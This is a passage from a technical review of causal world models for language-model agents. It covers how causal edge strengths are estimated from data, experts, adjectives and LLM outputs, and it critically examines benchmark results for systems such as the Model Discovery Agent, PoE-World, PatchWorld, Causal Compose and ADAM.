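The agent's own rule for offering discounts can create another kind of feedback. If it offers them after bad days, discount days will tend to fall in bad weeks, and the records will understate their effect on sales. The agent can correct for this by comparing days with similar recent sales, as long as it has sometimes withheld a discount after a bad day. Murphy therefore lists adequate coverage of the possible actions among the conditions for learning causal effects.

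An edge strength means little without the period it covers, because delayed effects can make a short-term estimate too high or too low. If some customers bring their purchases forward, a discount might add ten points to sales today and take away six tomorrow. Comparing only same-day sales would give a strength of 0.10, when the lasting gain is 0.04. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* accepts an arrow only if the response follows the action with a consistent lag. Murphy's system can add hidden stages between an action and its result, as it does when modelling how blood sugar responds to inputs.

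### Strengths from elsewhere

An owner who opens a second shop can sometimes safely reuse the first shop's numbers if only the mix of situations differs. At the first shop, a discount adds 30 points in the slow season and removes 10 in the busy season, for an average effect of 0.10. If the second shop is at a resort where 80% of days are busy, the average effect there is 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0.30 = −0.02. The first shop's average would have had the wrong sign, but the agent can keep the two seasonal strengths and only has to reweight them.

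Reweighting can't help if the customers respond differently, or if the graph lacks something that matters in the new place. Kulikowski and Weiss (1982), in *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation*, report an example of the second problem. American specialists had helped build CASNET, a program that diagnosed the eye disease glaucoma. When a researcher tested it on 12 complex cases in Japan, the one notable disagreement with the local doctor concerned a characteristically Japanese form of the disease. Twelve cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the edge strengths already in the program may have been fine.

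### Weights from experts

CASNET is also an early example of a causal graph whose link strengths nobody had measured by experiment. It represented glaucoma as a network of more than 100 internal states of the eye. Each causal link had a weight, which the developers could express in words, as in "elevated intraocular pressure usually causes cupping of the optic disc". Kulikowski and Weiss say that medical statistics were often incomplete, so an expert usually had to estimate the missing probabilities.

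They also found that doctors tended to give their rules in reverse, from a symptom to its probable cause. The probability of a cause given a symptom is useful for diagnosis, but it is a different number from the probability of the symptom given the cause. In the shop, 60% of high-sales days end in a stock-out, while 86% of stock-out days had high sales. An agent that asked a manager about the link and recorded 0.86 as the arrow's strength would predict far too many stock-outs.

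At a 1976 conference, 77% of the 44 ophthalmologists who rated CASNET's clinical proficiency called it expert or very competent. The ratings cover the whole program, so they are only indirect evidence for its weights.

QMR-DT, a system for diagnosis in general internal medicine, needed many more numbers because it had 40,740 arrows from 534 diseases to 4,040 findings, such as symptoms and test results. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) took these links from an older program, which graded from 1 to 5 how often patients with a disease have a finding. One of the older program's main developers gave a range of probabilities for each grade, and the team used the midpoints as the probability that the disease alone produces the finding. From the lowest grade to the highest, these were 0.025, 0.20, 0.50,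 0.80 and 0.985.

About ten diseases can cause the average finding. A full table would need a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations, but noisy-OR needs only ten weights and a "leak" probability for causes outside the model. If a patient has one disease with grade 3 and another with grade 2, the probability of the finding, ignoring the leak, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60.

This saving depends on the diseases acting independently. Shwe and colleagues give a case where they don't. A bone-marrow cancer and an overactive gland can both weaken the muscles by raising blood calcium. If one disease has already raised a patient's calcium too high, the other may not add an independent chance of weakness.

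They also admit that their network treats a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack. The number on that arrow reflects how common a history of smoking is among heart attack patients, so it may help with diagnosis, but it would be useless for predicting what happens if somebody gives up smoking.

Keeping disease frequencies separate from the weights on the arrows helps when the patients change. QMR-DT took the frequency of each disease from records of about 192,000 people discharged from American hospitals in 1984. A clinic with different patients could replace those frequencies and keep the weights, provided the diseases produce their symptoms in the same way there.

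### Weights from adjectives

Delphi, another system that DARPA funded, estimates edge strengths from the wording of reports. *Eidos, INDRA, & Delphi* (Sharp, Pyarelal and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a sentence about how "significantly increased conflict" drove many families in South Sudan from their homes in 2017. A reading program extracts a causal edge from conflict to migration and records the word "significantly". Delphi then turns the wording into a range of possible values for how fast migration changes as conflict changes.

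*Grounding gradable adjectives through crowdsourcing* (2018) describes where the values come from. Researchers asked members of the public how large a change they associate with words such as "small" or "slight", then fitted a statistical model to the answers. Slides from IVILab (2018), a laboratory that worked on Delphi, give the units as standard deviations from the mean. For example, if "a small increase in X causes a large decrease in Y" means that X rises by half a standard deviation and Y falls by two, the strength is −4.

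This gives a number to arrows that would otherwise have none, but the number reflects how people interpret words more than how large the effect is. The uncertainty bands around Delphi's forecasts reflect how much people disagreed about the adjectives. A narrow band would mean that people agree on what "significantly" means, even if the report's writer had greatly overestimated the effect of conflict. A writer may also choose "significantly" because the increase was newsworthy, without having a view on how much migration it caused.

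MITRE, which evaluated the system for the DARPA programme, tried it on a graph with about 20 variables. MITRE found the direction of the forecast plausible but thought it somewhat unclear how the model got its numbers. Sharp and colleagues were still developing a quantitative test, so the evidence supports the signs of Delphi's estimates better than their sizes.

### Asking a language model for the numbers

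A language model can supply a probability for any combination of causes someone can describe. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 80 published Bayesian networks from fields such as healthcare and finance. The researchers gave each model the arrows and asked for the probabilities, such as how likely a smoker is to have lung cancer.

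Most of the models came closer to the published figures than a guess that gives every outcome the same probability. With the variables' names swapped at random, the answers were only slightly better than random numbers, so the models were using what the questions were about. Asking about each outcome separately usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution. The networks were public, so some of the figures may have been in the training data.

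Nafar and colleagues then combined the estimates with data by treating them as imaginary observations:

p = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

Here q is the language model's estimate, c is the number of times the outcome occurred in n real cases, and α is the number of cases the estimate counts for. Suppose the model estimates a 0.4 probability of high sales on a slow-season discount day, and α is 10. If sales are low on the first three such days, the records alone would give a probability of 0, but the formula gives 4 / 13, or 0.31. After 300 such days, 90 of them with high sales, the formula gives 0.303, close to the 0.3 from the records alone, so the model's estimate then has little effect.

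In the study, the combination helped most when there were 3 to 30 cases. It still helped with 1,000, because some causes occur together so rarely that even a large dataset contains few examples. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did best. On nine classification tasks with network structures learned from data, the combination raised the average accuracy score from 0.63 to 0.70 when there were only 10 training cases. With all the training data, the improvement was not statistically significant.

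These results are encouraging for filling in a table, but an edge strength is the difference between two entries. Suppose a language model estimates 0.85 for a busy-season day with a discount and 0.62 for one without, when the true values are 0.80 and 0.70. Each estimate is within eight points of the truth, but the implied effect is 0.23 instead of 0.10, which is enough to make the agent offer a discount. Asking the model directly for the difference might help, but the study did not test this.

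The formula can't correct confounding either. If the graph omits the season, adding the manager's records will pull even a good first guess towards 0.40. Nafar and colleagues took their data from the same networks they were trying to recover, so their tests do not cover this problem.

They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks with nearly certain outcomes and worst of the language models on networks with less certain ones. They interpret this as overconfidence. All the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Nafar and colleagues recommend treating the estimates as starting points in high-stakes work, and first checking how reliable a language model is in the relevant field.

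### When rough numbers are enough

Many decisions do not need a precise estimate of an edge's strength. Kulikowski and Weiss observed that medical AI systems could mostly imitate expert reasoning with a few levels of certainty, such as "usually" and "sometimes". If a decision depends on whether the strength is above a threshold, the estimate needs to be more precise the closer the strength is to that threshold.

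A sensitivity analysis varies the numbers to see which ones change the decision. The discount becomes worthwhile only if its effect doubles, the extra profit from a high-sales day doubles, or its cost halves. The share of busy days makes no difference because the effect is the same in both seasons. The owner can therefore use a rough estimate of that share and put any further effort into estimating the discount's effect.

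The same method works for a confounder that nobody recorded. In a linear model, it adds to the misleading gap its own effect on sales multiplied by how much more common it is on discount days. For the season, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is why the records show 0.40 instead of 0.10. An owner who has no record of the season can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be for the discount's true effect to be below 0.20. A cause that raises the chance of high sales by 50 points would have to be more than 40 points more common on discount days. One that raises it by less than 20 points would not be enough, even if it were present on every discount day and no other day. The owner can probably judge whether a cause as strong as the first exists, even without measuring it.

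The agent should keep ranges as ranges when it passes them along the graph. If a discount adds 3 to 17 points to the chance of high sales, it adds 1.5 to 8.5 points to the risk of a stock-out. The known risk is 32.5%, so under a daily discount it rises to between 34% and 41%. That is precise enough for the decision about profit, but not for an owner who wants to keep the risk below 40%. An agent that stored only the midpoint would report 37.5% and miss the possibility that the risk exceeds 40%.

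Sometimes only the sign of an effect matters. If a supplier paid the whole cost of the discount, any increase in sales would make it worthwhile, as long as the owner did not mind the stock-outs. Signs are easy to combine: a discount raises sales, and high sales raise the risk of a stock-out, so a discount raises that risk. This fails when two paths have opposite signs. If staff ordered extra stock on discount days and this cut the risk of a stock-out by 8 points, the total effect would be 5 − 8 = −3 points, but you couldn't tell from the signs alone that discounts had made stock-outs rarer.

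## Learning mechanisms and variables

The edge strength of 0.10 describes only the discount that the shop has actually offered. Suppose that was a 10% discount and the owner wonders about 40%. To predict the effect, the agent needs the mechanism, and quite different mechanisms fit the same number. In one, the gain levels off as the discount gets larger. In another, it keeps growing, though more slowly than the discount. With d as the discount in per cent, the two rules could be

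- levelling off: gain = 0.2 × d / (10 + d)
- power law: gain = 0.1 × √(d / 10)

| Discount | Gain if it levels off | Gain under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 40% | 16 points | 20 points |

Telling these rules apart with 5% discounts would take more than 100,000 days. With 40% discounts, the gap between them is ten times as large, so it would take about a hundredth as many days.

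A mechanism can also have hidden stages. If customers tell each other about discounts, the effect of today's discount depends on how many people heard about yesterday's. Two shops might gain the same ten points from an occasional discount but respond very differently to a week of discounts.

Noise also affects a model's predictions. Suppose the shop stocks 80 coats and customers want 75 on an average day. A model without noise predicts that the coats never run out. If daily demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, customers want more than 80 coats on about 31% of days.

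### Proposing, fitting and testing mechanisms

Murphy designed the Model Discovery Agent to learn all three of these features from a small number of experiments. It works in a loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the system and the first observations, and proposes candidate mechanisms as equations with unknown constants.
2. An ordinary program fits the constants and gives each candidate a weight, which rises with the quality of the fit and falls with the number of constants.
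3. The program finds the experiment on which the candidates disagree most, and the agent runs it.
4. If the best candidate still predicts poorly, the language model proposes new ones, often after seeing where the old ones went wrong.

The language model does none of the arithmetic. In the simplest version, a candidate's weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2). This is the same BIC that can score causal graphs, in a form where lower is better:

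BIC = N × ln(RSS / N) + C × ln N

N is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared prediction errors, and C is the number of constants. A candidate that scores 6 points lower than another gets about 20 times as much weight.

For a possible experiment a, the disagreement is

V(a) = Σ p(m) × (μₘ(a) − μ̄(a))², summed over the candidates m

where p(m) is a candidate's weight, μₘ(a) is its prediction and μ̄(a) is the weighted average prediction. If the two discount rules had equal weight, V would be about a hundred times as large for a 40% discount as for a 5% one, so the agent would try 40%. The formula ignores what an experiment costs, which a shop could not afford to do.

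The weights compare candidates only with each other, so a high weight doesn't mean a candidate is right. For one simulated diabetes patient, a single model ended up with 99.81% of the weight, even though the simulator had 13 hidden variables and no candidate could have more than six. Murphy also notes that the language model may choose the allowed range for a constant after seeing the data. In the versions that average over this range, a narrow range around a good fit can inflate a candidate's weight.

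### Reactions, patients and neurons

Murphy tested the agent on three sets of simulated systems.

| Benchmark | Systems | Experiments given at the start | Experiments the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 57 enzyme reactions | 3 | 22 |
| GlucoseBench | 30 diabetes patients | 2 | 4 |
| NeuronBench | 6 neurons | 2 | 8 |

In ChemBench, an unknown law determines the speed of a reaction from seven inputs, such as concentrations, temperature and acidity. A run passes if its typical error on new conditions is below 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. The agent passed 74.9% of runs with 20 observations and 78.4% with 25. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier agent that combines a language model with a program that searches for formulas, passed 15.8% in both cases.

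The comparison probably favors the new agent, because it starts with nine standard laws of enzyme chemistry and LLM-AutoSciLab's developers tested their system with larger budgets. But the standard laws do not explain the whole result. At 15 observations, allowing the language model to propose further laws raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points overall, and by 40 points in the 48 worlds whose law was not among the nine. In a test on 12 worlds, choosing experiments by disagreement also cut the prediction error to about a third of the error with random experiments.

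Murphy also had the language model predict outcomes directly from the data, without writing a law, but this worked less well than the full loop. The language model did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those the agent had chosen, so an experiment that distinguishes between two formulas is not necessarily the most useful example for a language model.

The agent missed a law that looks easy, fractal kinetics, in which the reaction speed rises with the concentration C as a power law, C^α. After 15 observations, the agent had settled on a curve that levels off, Cⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ). The two curves are nearly the same when C is far below K, just as the two discount rules agree for small discounts. The agent failed with an error of 0.115, while LLM-AutoSciLab passed with 0.018.

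LLM-AutoSciLab's formula was a product of powers of all seven inputs, which happened to suit this world. In another world, where the speed levels off and also depends on an inhibitor and on temperature, LLM-AutoSciLab produced a formula of the same form, with temperature raised to the power of about 26. Its error was 0.750, compared with 0.033 for the new agent. Each system did well where the true law resembled the formulas it tended to produce.

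GlucoseBench modifies a simulator that the FDA accepted in place of animal trials for testing insulin control. The agent sees a noisy glucose reading every five minutes and an insulin reading every fifteen, and chooses the size and timing of meals and insulin doses. It must then predict how the same patient will respond to twelve new combinations of meals and doses. It predicted glucose much better than two standard statistical methods and the language model alone. For insulin, which is easier to predict, it only tied with the statistical methods.

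For one patient, the agent replaced a model that had four hidden states with one that had six. The new states represented a delay in insulin distribution and a lag in the glucose sensor. The simulator's equations contain such a sensor lag, so this addition seems to be a real discovery. In general, though, Murphy cautions that a state's name does not establish which part of the body it corresponds to.

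Each neuron in NeuronBench has one mechanism besides the standard ones that make it fire. The agent chooses among 90 patterns of electric current and gets 20 noisy voltage readings from each experiment. Random opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane strongly affects how often a neuron fires. In one example, a neuron fired about seven times where a noise-free version fired once.

Versions of the agent that simulated this randomness had errors about 70 to 80% lower than versions that left it out, and all of them beat direct prediction by the language model. In a separate test with two candidate mechanisms, a fit that left out strong channel noise gave high confidence to the wrong one. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the assumed mechanism.

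### Good predictions from a wrong mechanism

Murphy scores the agent on its predictions for new experiments, not on whether it found the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same results in every experiment in question. In the inhibitor world, for example, the law that passed was the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors.

This is a reasonable standard for an agent that only has to choose actions. If two mechanisms predict the same sales for every discount the shop might offer, it doesn't matter which one the agent uses. But people also read an explicit model. An owner who saw the levelling-off formula would probably conclude that discounts can never add more than 20 points, even though the shop had never tried a discount above 10%.

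A good score also applies only to the range tested. The new meals and insulin doses in GlucoseBench were within the range available in training, so the result is weak evidence about a meal twice as large as any the agent had seen.

McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that many incompatible mechanisms can produce nearly the same relationships in observational data, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation shows that a system has found the right one. Language models add to the risk of accepting a wrong mechanism because they tend to reduce many possible explanations to one fluent story. The Model Discovery Agent partly avoids this by keeping several candidates and running experiments to distinguish them, but the owner loses that benefit if they see only the top candidate. It would be more useful to show them all the surviving candidates, the range of conditions tested, and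 the nearest conditions where the candidates disagree.

### World models written as programs

An equation suits a chemical reaction, but much of what an agent deals with is easier to describe with rules, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small Python programs, each describing one such regularity in a video game. Their system combines the programs' predictions by multiplication:

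p(next state) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the prediction of program i and θᵢ is its weight. The system fits the weights to the observations, deletes programs whose weights are too low, and repeats the process as the agent plays.

Suppose one program for the shop gives high sales a probability of 0.7 on discount days, and another gives them 0.2 in the slow season. On a slow-season day with a discount, multiplying the two with weights of 1 and normalizing gives 0.37. Lowering the first program's weight to 0.64 gives the correct 0.30. The best weight for a program depends on which other programs apply at the same time, so the weight is not an edge strength.

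The system learned from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, its agent reached the first key and scored 100 points, while every other method scored 0, including a standard neural learner after 20 million steps. It also scored 100 on a rearranged level without a new demonstration. In Pong it lost by about 12 points on average, compared with 17 for WorldCoder, which writes one large program. The neural learner eventually won by 17.

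*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, where the agent has a single episode to explore a dangerous game and receives no goals or rewards. The paper's system, OneLife, writes laws that each have a condition and an effect. For example, a law about zombies makes no prediction when no zombie is present. The system adjusts a law's weight only on steps where that law's condition holds.

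The baseline used the same exploration and laws as OneLife but fitted the weights by PoE-World's method. OneLife did better on 16 of 23 scenarios, which covered skills from collecting wood to fighting. When the researchers mixed the true next state with altered, impossible ones, OneLife ranked the true one first more often than the baseline did, but still only 18.7% of the time. The baseline's figure was 10.8%, and guessing gave 8.5%. Not fitting the weights gave 13.0%, so in this game PoE-World's method was worse than no fitting.

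It was nevertheless good enough to pick the better of two plans in all three planning tests. In one, the agent could fight zombies at once or make a sword first. OneLife predicted 1.67 damage per second without the sword and 2.03 with it, while the true figures were 1.0 and 2.0. The predictions put the plans in the right order but gave only about a third of the sword's true benefit. An agent weighing that benefit against the effort of making a sword could easily have chosen wrongly.

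In the games above, the agent sees all or most of the state. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses text environments that hide important facts, such as what is in a closed drawer. Its system writes one program per environment. The program keeps a record of what is probably true, updates it after each action, predicts the next text and corrects the record when the real text arrives. To repair the program, the system replays recorded episodes, collects wrong predictions and shows up to 16 of them to a language model, which rewrites the program. The system accepts the new version only if it makes fewer or less serious errors on a separate set of episodes. This guards against programs that make no errors on the training episodes only because they have memorised them.

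The researchers then let an agent use the program to look one step ahead before each action. The table gives the average success rate over seven environments and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the predicted text matched the real text.

| World model | Text match | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.4% |
| PatchWorld, basic version | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld with a table of remembered texts | 0.69 | 72.9% |
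| PoE-World | 0.63 | 69.3% |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| Language model predicting directly | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| Language model trained to predict the text | 0.85 | 63.5% |

The basic version of PatchWorld came first among these. Its predictions required no calls to a language model, while a language model predicting directly used about 64,000 tokens per task. But the basic version scored only two points higher than having no world model, and that gain came entirely from one maze environment. Every success rate in the maze is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that it had very few test cases. Most of the drop from 76.4% to 72.9% also comes from this maze.

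The last row is stronger evidence that matching the text is the wrong target. That model predicted the text best by a wide margin, yet agents using it did worse than agents with no world model in five of the seven environments. Bai and colleagues explain that a prediction can get the wording right but miss the difference between a good action and a bad one. The same could happen in the shop, where the season changes sales five times as much as a discount does. A model that tracked the season and ignored discounts would forecast sales fairly well but would not help anyone decide on a discount.

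### Where the variables come from

All these systems need variables before they can learn mechanisms, and most get them from people.

| System | Source of its variables |
|---|---|
| Model Discovery Agent | Inputs and measurements supplied; the language model can add hidden states |
| PoE-World | An object detector that the researchers adjusted by hand for each game |
| OneLife | A structured description of the game, with more than 100 values |
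| PatchWorld | The language model chooses them when it writes the program |

In a talk about their work, Piriyakulkij and colleagues called this a limit of their approach, because "not everything is nice objects". PatchWorld is the most independent of the four, although its observations are already in words. Its variables also seem to matter more than any other part of the design. Removing the structured record from the version with remembered texts reduced the success rate from 72.9% to 48.4%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused.

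There may be no single correct set of variables. Murphy points out that scientists describe neurons at many levels, from individual channels to a simple switch, and look for the coarsest description that answers their question. For the shop, "high" or "not high" sales may be enough to decide on a discount, but not how many coats to order.

Causal representation learning searches raw observations, such as camera images, for variables. Kori and Russo describe the process for a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. A single pixel is a poor causal variable, since it may show the red block now and the table a moment later. The robot first has to turn the image into entities with attributes such as position and speed. It then has to add relations between entities, such as one block leaning on the other, before it can look for causal arrows.

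Identifiability results show how much of a causal world model the data can determine. The strongest form of identifiability would require any two models that fit the data to be identical, which is rarely possible. Kori and Russo therefore ask which differences in each part of the model can remain without affecting its use.

| Part of the model | What the data may leave open |
|---|---|
| Hidden state as a whole | Its coordinates may be mixed, rescaled or shifted |
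| Entities | Which internal slot holds which entity |
| Causal graph | Which of several Markov-equivalent graphs is right |
| Goals | Only the relabelling; each action must keep its value |

Mixed coordinates don't harm prediction, but they can mislead a person who reads the model. Suppose a network trained on the shop's data learns two numbers, A = S + D and B = S − D, instead of season (S) and discount (D). The probability of high sales is then 0.2 + 0.3 × A + 0.2 × B. A reader would see two strong causes, but nobody can change one without the other. Imposing a discount raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1, so the probability of high sales rises by only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10. Stronger assumptions about the data rule out such mixtures, so that each learned number corresponds to one real variable, though a person still has to work out its name and unit.

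The parts also have to label the blocks the same way. If the part that reads images swaps the two blocks' labels and the part that represents actions does not, the robot will push the red block and expect the blue one to move. Kori and Russo argue that the best policy carries over from one model to an equivalent one only if the same relabelling applies to states, actions and goals. Their paper offers no algorithm or experiment.

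The same concept can also refer to different data at different times. Suppose the owner adds a variable for the price of the shop's best-selling product. In January this is a coat that costs 100, and in April it is an umbrella that costs 15. The recorded price falls by 85, although nobody has changed a price. If the shop always sells more umbrellas in April than coats in January, the number sold also rises. An agent that treated these prices as values of one variable would wrongly conclude that customers respond strongly to price cuts.

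Giving each product its own variables avoids this error, and Kori and Russo let the set of entities change over time, so a new product can enter the model. The agent still has to match entities between one observation and the next. If a robot's vision system swaps its slots for the blocks between two images, the blocks will appear to trade places in the data, and the robot may learn a mechanism for something that never happened. The framework's condition on how states change uses the same relabelling before and after each step, so it assumes correct tracking.

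Posner and colleagues' bindings attach a general mechanism to particular variables, so the agent could reuse one rule about prices for coats and umbrellas. It would have to choose the binding again whenever the best-seller changed, and if it chose wrongly, it would apply a sound mechanism to the wrong product.

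## Experiments with agents that keep a causal graph

Several research groups have built language-model agents that keep some kind of causal model and compared them with agents that don't. The agents with causal models usually score higher. But the experiments are small, and most change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the causal model.

### How Causal Compose works

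*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* presents Causal Compose, a system Xinyuan Song and Zekun Cai designed for agents whose work divides into modules. A shop agent might have one module for payments and another for deliveries. If it has often seen a payment update followed by a shipment, it can predict that sequence well but still be wrong about what happens when it changes a payment itself.

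The system works in four stages:

1. Each module logs its state, the agent's actions and what changed afterwards. Modules share only short records of an action, the response elsewhere and the delay between them.
2. The system looks for arrows between modules. A candidate arrow needs enough trials, a response that follows the action, and a consistent direction and delay.
3. To predict the effect of an action, the system starts with the mechanism of the module where the action takes place and follows the accepted arrows to the others.
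4. The language model proposes an action. The system checks its prerequisites, predicts its effects, and asks for a revision if a prerequisite is missing or the effects conflict. After the action, it compares the result with the prediction and reports the difference to the agent.

The last stage is optional, and without it the causal model makes predictions but doesn't alter the agent's choices.

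Song and Cai also prove when such a model should beat one that only learns sequences. Roughly, the error due to confounding has to exceed the sum of the errors in the causal model's mechanisms along the paths to the outcome. In the shop, an agent that takes 0.70 from the manager's records overestimates the chance of high sales under an imposed discount by 0.15. A causal model with the right arrows but poor estimates could easily be off by as much, in which case it would be no better.

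In Song and Cai's simulation, stronger confounding raised the sequence model's squared error from 0.043 to 16.309, while the causal model's error stayed at 0.040. This agrees with the theory, but they gave the causal model the true graph, so the experiment didn't test how hard it is to learn one.

### Household and customer-service tasks

The main experiments used two public benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a simulated home, and tau-bench has agents serve simulated customers of a retailer or an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

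| World model | ALFWorld | tau-bench retail | tau-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Sequence model | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| True causal graph | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| Causal Compose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

Causal Compose came first in all three columns, but chance could explain much of its lead. The ALFWorld test had 134 tasks. If the results are treated as independent, the 12-point lead over the sequence model is just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the 8-point lead over the agent with no world model is not (p = 0.2). Every agent attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer answer.

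The score of 49.55% is also odd because, unlike the other ALFWorld scores, it does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 134. It may be an average over several runs.

The paper does not give the number of retail tasks. Most of the retail scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that many of the agents attempted only 21 tasks. If Causal Compose and the sequence model each attempted 21, a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Song and Cai ask readers to treat results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

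The sequence model is also a weak baseline. On ALFWorld and the retail tasks, agents did worse with it than with no world model, which accounts for part of Causal Compose's lead over it. On ALFWorld, an agent with handwritten task structure reached 45.52%, only four points below Causal Compose.

Agents with the true graph did worse than Causal Compose in every column, which is the most puzzling result. A learned graph cannot be more accurate than the true one, so Causal Compose's advantage must come from something else, such as the checks on actions, the way the prompt presents the graph, or luck. The paper's other results suggest that presentation matters. On the retail tasks, a variant labelled "No Constraint Verb" scored 48.57% and one labelled "Full Prompt" scored 54.29%. A causal model labelled "No Intervention" scored 23.81%, the lowest of all.

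In a separate test on tau-bench, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for agents with a learned graph. Song and Cai conclude that an agent benefits from causal information only if it can see how to use it when it makes a decision.

That seems plausible, but highlighting the goal might help an agent with no graph just as much, and the paper doesn't report testing this. The percentages would also be consistent with a test of only 20 tasks, in which case the larger improvement would be from 9 successes to 15.

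Building the system's graph from 140 records cost only 4.5 cents, and the agent needed only about one extra call to the language model per retail task. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, the average score rose from 14.80 to 17.67, while the number of calls fell from 12.5 to 7.2.

### Keeping an arrow after one success

Causal Compose's formal rule keeps an arrow after a single success. Song and Cai prove that it will find all the true arrows with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of trials for each arrow is at least

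N = ln(m / δ) / (q × r)

Here m is the number of true arrows, q is the lowest probability that the agent takes the relevant action in a trial, and r is the lowest probability that the system detects the response. For the shop's four arrows, with δ = 0.05 and q × r = 0.4, the agent needs 11 trials per arrow.

The theorem bounds only the chance of missing a true arrow, and more trials would make the graph worse by adding false ones. With the 5% rate of coincidences assumed earlier, the chance of accepting any given false arrow is already 43% after those 11 trials and rises to 92% after 50. Four variables allow 12 arrows, counting each direction separately, and eight of them are false in the shop. After 50 trials of each, the agent would accept about seven of those eight.

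Requiring at least 10 responses in 50 trials would avoid this. The agent would accept a given false arrow less than one time in a thousand, and would miss a given true one about as rarely.

The check for a consistent direction and delay probably removes many coincidences before they count as successes. In one test, the recovered graph had no false or missing arrows. But confounding can also produce a consistent direction and delay. Suppose an agent restocks its shelves every Friday and sales rise every Saturday because people have the day off. Sales will always rise one day after restocking, whether or not restocking has any effect.

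### Four other kinds of agent

*ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes a Minecraft agent that learns a causal graph from experiments in the game and plans with it. *CauProphet* describes an agent that keeps causal knowledge from one task to the next. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph to model an opponent in a game.

*Language Agents Meet Causality* (2025) proposed connecting language models to learned causal world models. In *Surgical Interventions for Causal Exploration with LLM-Based Agents*, Mercier (2025) tested such a combination in a simulated kitchen.

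The agents differ greatly in how much they had to learn for themselves.

| Agent | What it learned | What people supplied | What the main comparisons changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Compose | Arrows between modules | The division into modules | Type of world model; prompt |
| ADAM | Which items each action needs and produces | 41 ready-made actions; any starting items it had already seen | Steps for proposing and testing arrows |
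| Kitchen agents | Skills and beliefs about the kitchen | A causal network already trained on that kitchen | Access to the network's predictions |
| CauProphet | Causal claims and written explanations | Tools for causal analysis; weights for evidence | Several causal parts at once |
| SOM | Beliefs that might explain an opponent's moves | The observed variables | Parts of the graph, added in turn |

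Yu and Lu replaced the actions' names with letters, so ADAM had to find out what each action did. It tried an action several times with every item it had discovered so far and recorded which items it used up or gained. A language model then guessed which items the action required. ADAM tested the guess by removing one item at a time. If it could still obtain the product even once without an item, it removed that item's arrow from the causal graph.

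ADAM's rule is almost the reverse of Causal Compose's, since one counterexample removes an arrow. It suits Minecraft, where recipes are fixed, but in the shop it would delete the arrow from discount to sales the first time sales were high without a discount. It could also fail in Minecraft when either of two tools would do. If the guess included both tools, ADAM could succeed with either one missing, so it would drop both arrows.

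In the ordinary game, ADAM's graph differed from the correct one by about two arrows, compared with 32 for an empty graph. ADAM found diamonds in all three trials, taking 68 steps on average. Voyager, an earlier agent without a causal graph, succeeded in two of three trials and took 75 steps when given diamonds as an explicit goal. The paper's headline claim of a 2.2-fold speed-up applies to a version of ADAM that ran its experiments in parallel.

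Yu and Lu then changed the recipes, so that some of what the language model had learned about Minecraft was wrong. ADAM still obtained diamonds, while the other agents got no further than raw iron. This result is the better evidence for ADAM's approach, because an agent that relied on what the language model had learned should have failed.

The ablations give more direct evidence for the value of ADAM's experiments than for the value of its causal graph. Without the step that tests the graph's arrows, ADAM took up to 4.4 times as long to learn what an action did. When Yu and Lu replaced GPT-4 with a much smaller model trained on Minecraft facts, it learned only 5 of 35 actions correctly, and none after the recipes changed. These comparisons did not remove a finished graph from the planner, so they cannot show how much the graph helped once ADAM had learned it.

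ADAM could also start each experiment in a fresh copy of the game with any known items it chose, whereas an agent running a shop cannot rerun a previous day with one thing removed.

#### Predictions in a kitchen

Mercier used BISCUIT, a neural network that turns camera images into causal variables and predicts how an action will change them. One agent received the predicted result of its chosen action and could then choose a different one. It scored about 22 on a measure of how many interactions and skills it discovered, compared with just under 19 for the same agent without predictions, but a simpler agent with no causal model also scored about 22.

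Another agent used BISCUIT to choose experiments that would isolate one part of the kitchen at a time. It scored about 17.5, partly because each experiment used up a turn. Mercier also points out that most of what the agent learned wasn't useful later because the kitchen was so small.

BISCUIT's predicted images looked much like the real ones overall, but they had errors in the details that mattered most, such as whether a burner was on or an egg was on the counter. Much of the error arose when the network encoded the image, before it predicted anything. The result is therefore a poor test of whether a good causal model would help.

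#### Knowledge carried from task to task

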